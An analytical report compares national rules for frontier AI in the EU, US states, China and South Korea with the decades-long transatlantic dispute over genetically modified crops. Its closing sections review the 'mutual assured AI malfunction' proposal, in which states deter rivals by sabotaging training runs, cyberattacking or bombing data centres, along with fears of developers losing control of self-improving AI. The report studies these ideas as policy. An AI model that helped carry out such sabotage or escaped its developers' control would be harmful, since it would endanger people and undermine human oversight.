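# Can countries keep different rules for frontier AI without a treaty? Evidence from the long dispute over genetically modified crops

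## What regulatory divergence is and where national AI rules stand

Regulatory divergence, a lasting difference between countries' rules for the same technology, is common. Countries regulate pesticides, car emissions and personal data differently and still trade with one another. Their rules now also differ for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most of the leading developers are American (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI compete with them. Their models reach users abroad in two ways. With hosted access, the model stays on the provider's servers and users send it requests over the internet. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained parameters, and anyone with enough hardware can download and run them.

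No treaty specifies how developers must test or release frontier AI models, though the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI commits its parties to general principles of human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments have therefore written their own rules, which differ. It is unclear whether countries can live with these differences for decades or will end up in disputes over them.

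### Three outcomes and their signs

Under stable divergence, countries' rules stay different for years while trade continues and disputes stay within limits that both sides accept. Conflict is escalating retaliation over the rules, such as tariffs, market bans, coercion or sabotage. Under convergence, the rules grow alike until a developer faces much the same duties everywhere.

An observer can tell whether regimes are converging or diverging by watching the rules, the trade and the penalties. For the rules, it helps to list what the maker of one product must do in each country before and after release, because statutes that use the same terms, such as "risk" and "transparency", can still impose very different duties. If the lists become more alike over the years, the regimes are converging, whatever their governments call it.

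Divergence can count as stable even if it disrupts some trade. A company may withhold one product from one market, or launch it there six months late, while the rest of its business continues. Penalties are harder to interpret because even friendly countries sometimes penalise each other, so the test is whether the penalties escalate. A fixed tariff that a tribunal has authorised and that ends with a settlement is within accepted limits, but tariffs that grow with each round of retaliation and spread to unrelated goods are not.

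Some situations fit none of the three outcomes. Trade can stop without anyone retaliating because providers decide that a market is not worth the trouble, which is still a failure of stable divergence. Countries also quarrel over technology for reasons unrelated to each other's safety rules, especially military rivalry. This report counts a dispute as conflict only when it is about those rules.

The difference between the rules is also only sixteen months old, too recent to show whether it is stable. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the first American state law on frontier models took effect in January 2026.

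### The rules as of December 2026

The European Union has the fullest set of binding rules. *Patchwork vs Framework*, by the lawyers Bowen and Lölfing, describes how the EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models. Every provider must keep technical documentation, comply with copyright law and summarise its training data. Providers of models "with systemic risk" have further duties. This class includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic) and any other that the European Commission designates. Their providers must also test the model by attacking it, assess systemic risks, secure the model, and report energy use and serious incidents. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act covers any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever its headquarters, and in some cases it covers systems abroad whose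 output people use in the EU. The EU has postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028.

Bowen and Lölfing contrast European rules, which control access to the market, with American rules, which let authorities step in afterwards. This contrast is right for high-risk uses, where a system must pass an assessment before sale, but overstated for frontier models. No European authority approves a general-purpose model before release. The provider notifies the Commission that its model has crossed the threshold, does the required work itself, and answers for it later. On frontier models, the EU is closer to some American states than the contrast suggests.

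California came first among those states. Its Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in effect since 1 January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework each year, file a report when they release or substantially change a frontier model, send catastrophic-risk assessments to the state's emergency office every quarter, and protect whistleblowers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so a company that trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations must carry out a systemic-risk assessment for the EU, but the Californian act does not cover that model.

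New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, adds a requirement to report incidents within 72 hours. On 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a law that requires large developers to report the risks of their models (Northern Public Radio, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Dougherty (2026), in a report with the same title, traced the law's text to the Californian and New York laws and described a push for states to build a national framework in place of Congress. The Illinois law also requires independent outsiders to audit developers' safety practices every year, which no other state had required, according to Edinger (2026) in *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*.

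The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI. An executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme. The National Security Agency would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered". Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence.

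Ten days later, the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic about its Mythos and Fable models, which had shown strong hacking abilities. The letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could have access to them. Anthropic could not separate foreign from American users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), officials had never before treated a model itself as a controlled export, and for years they had advised companies that remote use of software was not an export. The department exempted some trusted partners on 26 June and soon withdrew the controls altogether, as Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The episode cut off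 users abroad, but it was not conflict in the sense defined above because the controls were not a response to another country's AI rules.

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group, at the US government's request, and the wide release came after officials agreed to it in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law. The think tank is a critic of the administration, and its evidence comes from two companies in one summer. Still, a developer that has watched a competitor lose its whole market overnight has good reason to treat a voluntary request as an order. The administration finished its framework for testing AI models in August. It had not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News in *White House framework for testing AI models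 remains hidden*. In mid-October Conner (2026), who also wrote the think tank's analysis, could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Other countries cannot copy or formally accept the test while its contents are secret.

These rules may change soon. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that three senators were negotiating a bill to impose a duty of care on developers, let the government block unsafe models subject to court challenge, and override state AI laws. The bill's text was not public as of 14 September. President Trump has also ordered his administration to pre-empt state AI laws and cut funding to states that resist. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, and WilmerHale's *The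 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts hearings on how companies test models before release and on the hosting of Chinese open-weight models.

China regulates services more than models. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China, but not to research or internal use. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The measures rely on penalties in existing laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, and allow officials to suspend a service. They also cover foreign providers, whose services the authorities may block for violations. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* attributes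 the differences between the EU, the United States and China to their values, industries and institutions, with the EU emphasizing rights, the United States private enterprise, and China a balance of development and social stability.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Under its implementing decree, developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. The act applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users, and large foreign companies must appoint a local representative. Fines are capped at 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised to wait at least a year before imposing any. The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier AI, but its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers.

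| | Who must comply | Duties around release | Penalties | Foreign providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Providers of general-purpose models; more above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation, copyright compliance, data summary; risk assessment and testing for the largest | Up to €15m or 3% of turnover | Yes, if they place a model on the EU market |
| US, federal | Nobody by statute | Voluntary early access for the government | None in the order; export controls in reserve | Not mentioned in the order |
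| US, states | Large frontier developers | Safety framework and release reports (California); incident reports (New York); yearly audit (Illinois) | Up to $1m per violation in California | California looks at compute and revenue, not location |
| China | Providers serving the mainland public | Security assessment and filing for influential services; labels | Existing laws; suspension | Yes; authorities may block them |
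| South Korea | AI businesses; more from 10²⁶ operations | Risk assessment and reduction | Up to 30m won | Yes, if they affect Korean users |

The differences are real, then, and governments have had little time to quarrel over them. Genetically modified crops offer a much longer record.

### Genetically modified crops and the split of the 1990s

A genetically modified (GM) crop is a plant to which scientists have added genes in the laboratory, often from another species. Two traits account for most of the GM crops that farmers grow. One lets the plant survive a weedkiller that the farmer sprays on the whole field, and the other makes it produce a protein from a soil bacterium that kills certain insects.

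With the techniques of the 1990s, scientists had little control over where a new gene landed in the plant's DNA. The position can change how strongly the gene works or disturb a neighbouring gene, so regulators treat each successful insertion, which they call an event, as a separate product. The insect-resistant maize MON 810 is one event, and a maize with the same gene in another position is another. No international body approves events. National law, or EU law in Europe, governs food and environmental safety, so a seed company submits its evidence separately in each country that will grow or import the crop, and each government decides for itself. Many governments also decide separately on growing the crop and importing the harvest.

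The American approach took shape in 1986, when the federal government decided that existing laws on food, pesticides and plant pests were enough for biotechnology. Officials were to judge a product by its characteristics, not by how it was made. In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied this principle to food. A GM tomato, for example, needed no special approval or label unless it differed materially from an ordinary tomato. The agency invited companies to consult it before selling a new GM food but did not require them to. Companies routinely did so, which is relevant to judging the voluntary scheme of 2026.

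The European Community took the opposite approach in 1990. Its directive on the deliberate release of genetically modified organisms regulated them because of how they were made. Anyone who wanted to plant or sell one needed prior authorisation, decided case by case, and national governments had a say in each decision.

For several years this difference in rules caused little trouble, because hardly any GM produce crossed the Atlantic. That changed in 1996, when American farmers first planted weedkiller-tolerant soybeans on a large scale and exporters shipped the harvest mixed with ordinary beans. That March, after years of official reassurance, the British government had admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably passed to people who ate beef, and many Europeans had stopped trusting what governments told them about food. Environmental groups protested against the unlabelled soybean cargoes.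 In January 1997 the European Commission authorised a GM maize against the wishes of most member governments, and Austria and Luxembourg promptly banned it. New approvals stopped in 1998, and in June 1999 five governments declared that they would block any more until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. The halt lasted until 2004 and led to a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Approvals then resumed under stricter European law, and the two systems have remained far apart.

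Both legal approaches to genetically modified crops were in place by 1992, but the dispute began only after trade had grown large and trust had collapsed for reasons unrelated to biotechnology. The first sixteen months of calm over frontier AI are therefore weak evidence that the calm will last.

The crop dispute is useful because it is well documented and has continued for nearly thirty years between close partners. The United States and the EU have been allies and major trading partners throughout, while disagreeing about the safety of something they traded in bulk. The dispute is a much poorer guide to relations between the United States and China, where military rivalry affects any argument about technology.

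The transatlantic differences over GM food and AI may have different causes. Wary shoppers drove much of the European resistance to GM food, while public opinion on AI looks less divided, at least in one survey. *How Wide is the Atlantic?* (Gundani-Charumbira, 2026) describes the survey, in which Andreas Jungherr and colleagues asked 9,000 people in nine countries about AI in the military and policing. Germans and Americans gave broadly similar answers. Most uses scored above the midpoint of the scale, but weapons that kill without human control met resistance in both countries. The questions did not cover the release of frontier models, so the result is only suggestive. European opinion on GM food was also less settled before 1996 than it later became.

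## The view that divergence can last without a treaty

The view that countries will keep separate AI rules for decades rests on four claims. First, countries weigh the same risk differently, for lasting reasons. Second, companies can adapt what they sell to each market. Third, a quarrel over the rules usually harms both sides more than the difference itself does. Fourth, having several sets of rules helps show which ones work, so the variety is itself valuable. Few authors make all four claims. Scholars of the dispute over GM crops have mostly explained why the difference lasted and why the quarrel stayed limited, while writers on AI have mostly praised the variety.

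### Why national rules stay apart

The fullest account of the crop dispute is *When Cooperation Fails* (2009), by the political scientist Mark Pollack and the lawyer Gregory Shaffer, who summarised it on the law blog Opinio Juris in *The Interaction of International and Domestic Law* (2010). They argue that interest groups on each side exploited existing cultural and institutional differences, helped by chance events, notably the European food scandals of the 1990s. They reject the idea that Americans simply like risk and Europeans fear it. In their view, the split could have turned out otherwise, but both systems resisted change once they were in place. Reviewing the book in *Who Decides and Why?* (2010), the legal scholar Rebecca Bratspies compared this to a founder effect in biology, where the traits of a few first settlers shape the whole later population.

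Writers on AI tend to give deeper causes for divergence. *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) traces the gap between European and American AI rules to history and culture. It argues that the EU's rules aim more at stability and reducing risk than at universal rights, which gives other countries less reason to copy them.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If culture drives the rules, differences between countries should last from the start. If Pollack and Shaffer are right, rules last only after people have organised around them, which has hardly happened with frontier AI. The EU has already postponed part of its AI Act, and Congress may yet override the American state laws. So the crop dispute shows that differences can last once rules are entrenched, but not that frontier AI rules will become entrenched.

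American and European officials met for years to look together for the best policy on genetically modified crops, but they did not settle their differences. Pollack and Shaffer judge the talks largely a failure, because a heated public argument with money at stake destroys the conditions that joint reasoning needs. Each government also took the issue to whichever international body was most likely to favour it, which politicised even the Codex Alimentarius, the UN-backed commission that writes voluntary food standards.

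Leonelli takes the argument furthest in *Introductory Overview*, the opening chapter of a book on GM regulation, where she holds that these conflicts "cannot and should not be solved". She argues that deliberation produces agreement mainly among people who already share values and goals. On GM crops, people disagree about which uncertain risks deserve regulation and what kind of farming they want, so she thinks more evidence would not bring them together and the opposing views should coexist.

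### How the crop dispute stayed limited

In 2006 a WTO panel ruled against the EU. In Pollack and Shaffer's reading, the panel avoided setting a standard for how safe a GM crop must be and insisted mainly on proper procedure. The European Commission could therefore comply, at least in part, by moving applications forward while keeping European law.

According to Pollack and Shaffer's *An Initial Response* (2010), the Commission next tried to overturn national bans on every GM crop that the EU's food safety authority had judged safe, but member governments voted this down. It then stopped fighting over cultivation, which most European governments opposed, and concentrated on import approvals for the few crops that mattered to American and Canadian exporters. Canada withdrew its complaint in July 2009, after the Commission had approved a crop that Canadian farmers wanted to export. The United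 States, which had suspended the arbitration over how much it could retaliate, imposed no sanctions.

The Commission's choice worked because the two sides cared about different things. European campaigners and governments objected most to GM plants in European fields, while American farmers mostly wanted to sell animal feed. It also helped that American farmers and seed companies had grown wary of planting new varieties before the main export markets had approved them, a caution the industry calls launch stewardship. Even American regulators became slightly stricter, requiring more trials before the commercial release of many GM seeds. Pollack and Shaffer concluded that governments could manage the dispute but were unlikely to settle it soon.

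Later evidence mostly supports this view. *Unspoken SPS-Plus and SPS-Minus Aspirations* (2021), a study of the trade agreements that both sides signed after the ruling, found no further WTO litigation on the matter. Neither side systematically used those agreements to spread its own approach to biotechnology. The study suggests that the EU may have chosen an "efficient breach", in which a government keeps an unlawful policy because it values the policy more than it fears the legal risk. AICGS (2013), an American institute for German studies, recommended similar restraint when the EU and the United States began negotiating a free trade agreement. It proposed keeping open the option of leaving GM crops out so that the larger deal could succeed.

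The same study also shows that the United States was less restrained with countries outside the EU, which it pressed to change their rules. In their 2020 trade deal, it obtained China's promise to decide on GM applications within 24 months. In its aims for a trade agreement with Britain, it asked for a commitment that Britain would not press other countries to adopt rules without a scientific basis. Separate regimes may therefore be stable for the EU, a partner of the United States' own size, but much less so for smaller countries.

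### Whether companies can adapt

The farmers Pollack and Shaffer describe adapted by waiting. AI companies can adapt in other ways, since a provider that offers only hosted access can change filters, labels and features country by country. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* argues that incompatible national rules are "not a failure" and that the companies that learn to work with them will shape the technology. The article is about how banks, hospitals and city governments adopt AI, and these institutions are the easiest case for national rules because they cannot leave the country.

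According to Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge*, large companies can easily maintain separate legal teams for each jurisdiction, while mid-sized ones must either sell in fewer countries or risk breaking a rule. The number of rules is growing quickly. ProMarket reported that a Swiss-based tracker counted more than 450 policy and enforcement steps aimed at AI providers in a single year. Some companies leave instead, as Google did when it withdrew its search engine from China rather than censor results. ProMarket notes that such an exit protects a country's rules but may deprive its people of the best technology.

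The uneven burden matters less for frontier AI than for ordinary software because most leading developers are large. Tailoring can still fail when rules change suddenly, as it did when the American export order of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models. That order was based on nationality, which is harder to check than location, so it is a severe test of whether companies can adapt.

### A pluralist agenda for trade law

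If national differences are going to last, trade law has to handle them. Liu and Lin (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Trade Governance*, propose what they call a pluralist agenda. They start by asking whether a "robot lawyer" counts as a good or a service, how self-driving cars should behave in an unavoidable crash, who owns works that a computer generates, and when software may decide about people. They find that countries answer each of these questions differently because the answers rest on moral and political commitments. For example, in 2017 a German ethics commission ruled out choosing between crash victims by age or sex, while some American scholars took a more pragmatic view.

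Liu and Lin conclude that the WTO should defer to local values and avoid strong harmonisation. One reason is that the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade generally requires members to base their product rules on relevant international standards, so a private body's voluntary standard can become binding in effect. Liu and Lin want trade judges to be strict about which AI standards should have that force. They favour cooperation through looser channels, such as a WTO task force or networks of regulators. Their model is the Global Financial Innovation Network, which financial regulators launched in 2019. They also want trade rules to let small groups of countries try their own arrangements. They expect this approach to bring some national rules closer together and consider the remaining differences inevitable.

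In *Fragmentation and the Future*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) raised related doubts about a single world body for AI. Such a body might be slow and brittle, and it is hard to write demanding rules that enough countries will join. They also thought a central body could do some things better, such as stopping governments and companies from choosing whichever forum suits them best.

Liu and Lin add a caveat that weakens their own case. They expect the countries with the strongest technology and the best data to dominate, which could open a new divide between rich and poor countries. They also recall that Antigua won a WTO case over American limits on online gambling but, more than a decade later, was losing hope of any payment. The WTO had authorised Antigua to retaliate, but Antigua was too small to do much harm to the American economy, and the dispute never escalated. The lack of escalation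 in such a case does not show that both sides accept the difference in their rules.

### Variety as an experiment

The argument for welcoming diverse regimes, rather than just tolerating them, is that nobody yet knows how to regulate AI well. Zhang (2025), in *Let a Thousand AI Regimes Bloom*, applies this argument to the American states, where lawmakers had introduced 210 bills on private-sector AI by October 2025. She argues that states with stricter and looser rules are running experiments, and that other states can copy the rules that work and drop the ones that fail. China's central government can act faster, but its mistakes affect the whole country at once.

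However, Zhang predicts that patchworks of rules converge as companies adopt the strictest workable standard everywhere. Learning should also lead to convergence, because a regulator who discovers the best rule has no reason to keep a worse one. The argument from experiment therefore justifies temporary divergence, and it can support permanent divergence only where countries want different results.

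Zhang's leading example raises another difficulty. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have put heavy duties on frontier developers, and the state later passed a narrower disclosure law. Zhang attributes this outcome to competition for investment, which makes states avoid rules that drive companies away. If she is right, states are learning which rules companies will tolerate, which doesn't show whether those rules prevent harm. It may take a long time to learn whether they prevent rare disasters, since ten years without one under lax rules could be luck.

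Genetically modified crops are a discouraging precedent because the American and European systems have run side by side for about thirty years and the comparison has not changed either side's mind. This fits Leonelli's explanation that the two sides draw different conclusions from the same evidence and do not even ask the same scientific questions.

Governments would also have to share what they find. The German Marshall Fund's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"*, a report on American state lawmakers' visit to Paris and Brussels in December 2025, says that lawmakers often lack a full picture of what other jurisdictions have tried, even on child safety, where they largely agree. It proposes a shared repository of audit reports and test results. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) acknowledges that sharing is harder for the most capable models, because rivalry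 makes governments less willing to share assessments and weaknesses. It recommends starting with domestic plans and bilateral deals, such as those between the United States and Britain, arguing that an imperfect arrangement now is better than a perfect one later. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book by the AI governance scholar Matthijs Maas, finds the hope of learning across institutions "very glass-half full" when international law is so weak.

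### Different rules with the same effect

*Beyond the AI arms race*, by the Cambridge researcher Aleksei Turobov (2026), is the broadest recent defence of diverse AI regimes. It reports on a study of 1,041 policy documents from international bodies such as the UN, NATO and the African Union. Turobov had expected fragmentation but found similar priorities pursued by different means. On transparency, for example, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC relies on officials who approve a system before its use, while the Southeast Asian group ASEAN relies on telling people when AI affects a decision about them. Turobov calls this functional equivalence and urges governments to ask whether a partner's rules protect people equally well, without requiring the same wording. He argues that diverse regimes would be more resilient than a single world regime because when politics blocks one channel, others stay open.

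The evidence is weaker than the number of documents suggests. Declarations by international bodies set out broad goals for AI policy, which governments can easily agree on. But frontier developers have specific duties, and it is much harder to judge whether, for example, the yearly outside audit in Illinois protects people as well as the risk assessment that the EU requires providers to do themselves.

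### What the view takes for granted

Countries can keep different rules for long only if they can enforce them at their borders. They could do this for crops because customs officers could stop a ship and test its cargo. For AI, Liu and Lin cite Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu, who argued in the 2000s that national governments do control the internet on their own territory. That argument supports the view that divergence can last, but it concerns websites and online services, and open-weight models are harder to control.

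Lasting divergence without a treaty also needs governments that would rather contain a dispute than win it. Pollack and Shaffer give good evidence of this for the United States and the EU, two allies with much else to trade. It is less certain that this still describes American policy, given the tariff threats over EU technology laws that the German Marshall Fund mentions.

Defenders of lasting divergence assume that the harm from weak rules stays mostly in the country that has them, and they support this assumption less than any other. Liu and Lin's self-driving cars injure people where they drive, and Zhang's examples, such as companion chatbots and rent-setting software, chiefly affect residents of the state that permits them. Pollack and Shaffer do urge governments to consider how their rules affect others, but one effect they stress comes from strict rules, which can discourage investment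 in poorer countries. Only Turobov faces the problem. He grants that small groups may soon mount serious attacks with AI on ordinary hardware, and he takes this as a reason for many overlapping institutions. Overlap helps if any one institution can stop the attack, but if the attacker needs only one country with lax rules, having more regimes gives the attacker more places to look for one.

Others who favour variety make an exception for the gravest risks. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) want many centres of authority so that people can experiment, but they assign catastrophic risks to central institutions and accept temporary centralisation when fast progress sets off a race to the bottom. Their scheme is for liberal democracies, and they leave open how it would work elsewhere. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*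 (2025) makes no such exception. It advises the United States to focus on domestic rules because international institutions are weakening and every country has a claim to sovereignty over such a general technology. These are reasons to expect no treaty soon, even if one country's weak rules caused harm everywhere.

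## The view that divergence ends in conflict

Other writers expect governments to fight over each other's AI rules, for commercial or security reasons. Strict rules cost foreign companies money, and those companies can ask their own governments to retaliate. Loose rules may alarm a rival government so much that it attacks the AI projects those rules allow. The commercial argument fits the United States and the EU best, and the security argument fits the United States and China. The dispute over GM crops can therefore test the commercial argument but not the security one.

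### From a strict rule to a tariff

A country with few producers of its own can regulate a product strictly at little cost to its industry, because the cost falls on foreign companies, which have no votes there. *France, the United States, and the Biotechnology Dispute* (Vogel and Cadot, 2001) argues that market access was central to the crop dispute because American and Swiss companies had a head start in biotechnology.

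The imbalance in AI is large too. According to Chhangani and Kumar's *What drives the divide in transatlantic AI strategy?* (2025), the United States produced about forty large foundation models (general-purpose models that other products build on) in 2025, China about fifteen and the EU about three. They also cite an estimate that three American cloud companies power about 70% of European digital services. So the AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models fall mostly on American companies.

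Companies that lose sales can then turn to their own government. In the United States they can petition under Section 301, a law that lets the government investigate foreign trade practices and respond with tariffs. The US government has already used such investigations against foreign digital rules. A government can also link the rule to something the other country needs more, such as car exports or military protection. This is the most dangerous step because the WTO caps the retaliation it authorises at roughly the trade lost, while a threat to withdraw military protection has no such cap.

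Governments may also fight over a small market because of the precedent it could set. The Cato Institute's *Looming Trade War over Plant Biotechnology* warned that if the EU could ban GM food without proof of harm, the whole trading system would be open to arbitrary interruptions. The same reasoning applies to AI because firms and governments outside the EU tend to adopt EU rules, given the size of the EU market, a pattern known as the Brussels effect. A government that expects other countries to copy the AI Act therefore has a reason to resist it beyond protecting sales in Europe.

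However, European governments could keep a GM crop out for years whatever its maker did, whereas a general-purpose AI model needs no approval before release. The complaint against AI rules therefore concerns costs and fines, which are easier to bargain over than exclusion.

### Bernauer's forecast of a trade war

Around 2000, many people expected the crop dispute to turn into a trade war. *More than a Food Fight*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reported that commentators were predicting a major collision between the United States and Europe over hormone-treated beef, bananas and GM foods. The prediction was reasonable, since the United States had put tariffs on European goods over both beef and bananas in 1999.

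The political scientist Thomas Bernauer developed the fullest version of this argument in *Genes, Trade, and Regulation* (2003). He explained the split partly by interest groups, since environmental and consumer groups were stronger in the EU and producers were stronger in the United States. He also pointed to federal structure, arguing that common European rules rose towards the level of the most cautious member states. In the United States, rules would rise that way only if large states set strict standards that producers elsewhere had to meet to keep selling there.

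Bernauer concluded that existing policies would not ease the tension and that the risk of a full-blown trade conflict was high. He also concluded that investment might fall until the technology stagnated or declined. He thought continued conflict would split farm markets, burden the WTO with disputes it could not easily solve, and discourage rich countries from including biotechnology in their aid programmes. He recommended strong regulators backed by liability law, compulsory labelling so that buyers could choose, and support for developing countries.

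The trade war did not happen. The United States won its WTO case but did not impose sanctions, as Pollack and Shaffer recounted. The technology did not decline either. Farmers planted about 68 million hectares of GM crops in 2003 and roughly 200 million two decades later. But Bernauer was right that the two regulatory systems would stay apart and that fear of losing export markets would hold back some products. Monsanto, for example, shelved a GM wheat in 2004 after foreign buyers said they would refuse it.

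A single peaceful outcome cannot prove that the risk of conflict was never high. As the argument predicts, strict rules hurt foreign producers, who got their government to act. But the government did not escalate, partly because the EU could admit some imports without opening its fields to the crops. The outcome for AI therefore depends on whether the EU can make a similar partial concession, such as simpler paperwork, that satisfies American companies without giving up the rule.

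Bernauer's point about federal structure also suggests that differences over AI are less likely to end in conflict than differences over crops. The US government will find it harder to call European requirements an attack on American companies while California, New York and Illinois impose similar ones. But the Trump administration also opposes the state laws, so it can object to both without contradicting itself.

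### Grotto's comparison of GM crops and AI

Andrew Grotto compares genetic modification with AI in *Genetically Modified Organisms: A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance*. He begins by describing genetic modification without naming it, in terms that would also suit AI. In his account, mostly American companies developed the technology, with help from government research money, and it promises longer lives and less poverty. Most scientists and policy elites consider its products safe, but some commentators warn that careless or malicious uses could cause a planet-wide catastrophe, and science fiction has long portrayed it as a villain.

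The commercial argument depends on these similarities, namely an American lead and a fear of disaster that regulators elsewhere can cite. The comparison is weaker on expert opinion. American officials could say that European governments were ignoring the science on GM food, and the WTO's agreement on food, animal and plant safety (the SPS Agreement) helped their case because it requires safety measures to be based on risk assessment. Experts are far more divided over frontier AI, and some of the best-known warnings come from people who built it. A government with strict AI rules can quote American experts in its defence, which makes it harder to accuse of protectionism. But the same warnings give governments a reason to fear what happens in countries with loose rules.

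### Sabotage as a substitute for a treaty

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. As Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate its argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a state with sole control of such a system could invent new weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and might even disable their nuclear deterrent. A state that built the system and lost control of it would endanger everyone, including its allies. Other states therefore have strong reasons to stop the project before it succeeds.

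Rival governments could corrupt a training run, launch a cyberattack or, at the extreme, bomb a data centre. If every government expects this, each will hold back from the most dangerous projects, a condition the paper calls "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Its main example of a project that would trigger sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers. Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage is feasible because frontier training takes place in huge, hot data centres that are hard to put underground, most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of chips for months or years.

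The paper is more about a race than about regulation, and only one of the two fears it describes concerns another country's rules. A government that fears domination by a rival would fear it even if the rival's developers followed identical safety rules. But a government that fears those developers will lose control of their system is objecting to what the rival's law allows. Shared safety rules could therefore reduce the fear of accidents but not the fear of domination.

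### The critics' case

The main published reply was *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation. They argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would be too unreliable to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to strike. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoid attention, and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also doubted that the threat would deter anyone, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Mazarr repeats the main points in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

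Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most of these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without their proposal. They want governments to reduce the dangers by discussing red lines, agreeing on steps of escalation and letting each other inspect data centres. They accept that the threat may not stop a determined rival, but argue that it would raise the rival's costs and steer it towards less risky methods. They also argue that red lines need not be exact. The United States has never said precisely what would provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has brought down its power grid by cyberattack. Their reply is more convincing about what causes the danger than about whether sabotage would work. It also supports the forecast of conflict, because it implies that escalation is likely unless governments cooperate.

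Other critics doubt that sabotage would achieve much. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that favours halting frontier development, notes that developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy, and that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. A state that wanted to do more than delay its rival would have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which is much more dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that the attacker would also face deterrence, since the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

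Mutual sabotage may also stop being possible as companies protect their models better. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that it requires a project's security to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for a rival government to watch and disrupt the project. If cyberattacks stopped working, states could threaten only missile strikes, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls dangerously unstable.

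It is also uncertain whether any state would face the threat that the argument assumes. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI could not make it safe to strike a well-prepared nuclear power first, because the attacker could not rehearse the strike and the defender could use decoys and keep systems offline. In the same collection, Mueller replies, in effect, that a government might attack if it believes its rival is close to such a capability, whether or not it is right. Mazarr sees little sign of that belief so far. He says that American officials assume they are ahead, and that Chinese experts mostly expect a gradual contest in which the use of AI matters as much as the quality of the best model.

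Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimates the probability of each step in the argument. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that China would expect a near-total loss of power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he puts the chance that China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months at 60%, and the chance that the United States then backs down also at 60%. Together, these estimates imply about a 25% chance of the outcome that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect. They also imply roughly a 17% chance that China acts and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). These are one analyst's guesses, but the risk would be serious even if the probabilities were much lower.

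### Conflict or uneasy stability

Whether mutual sabotage counts as conflict depends on how far it goes. If the threat alone is enough, both countries avoid the same dangerous projects while keeping different rules on everything else. That would be a narrow form of convergence, which each side enforces by threatening the other. Hendrycks and Khoja say a minimal version of this arrangement needs no new treaty, though they think a more stable one would need verification and enforcement.

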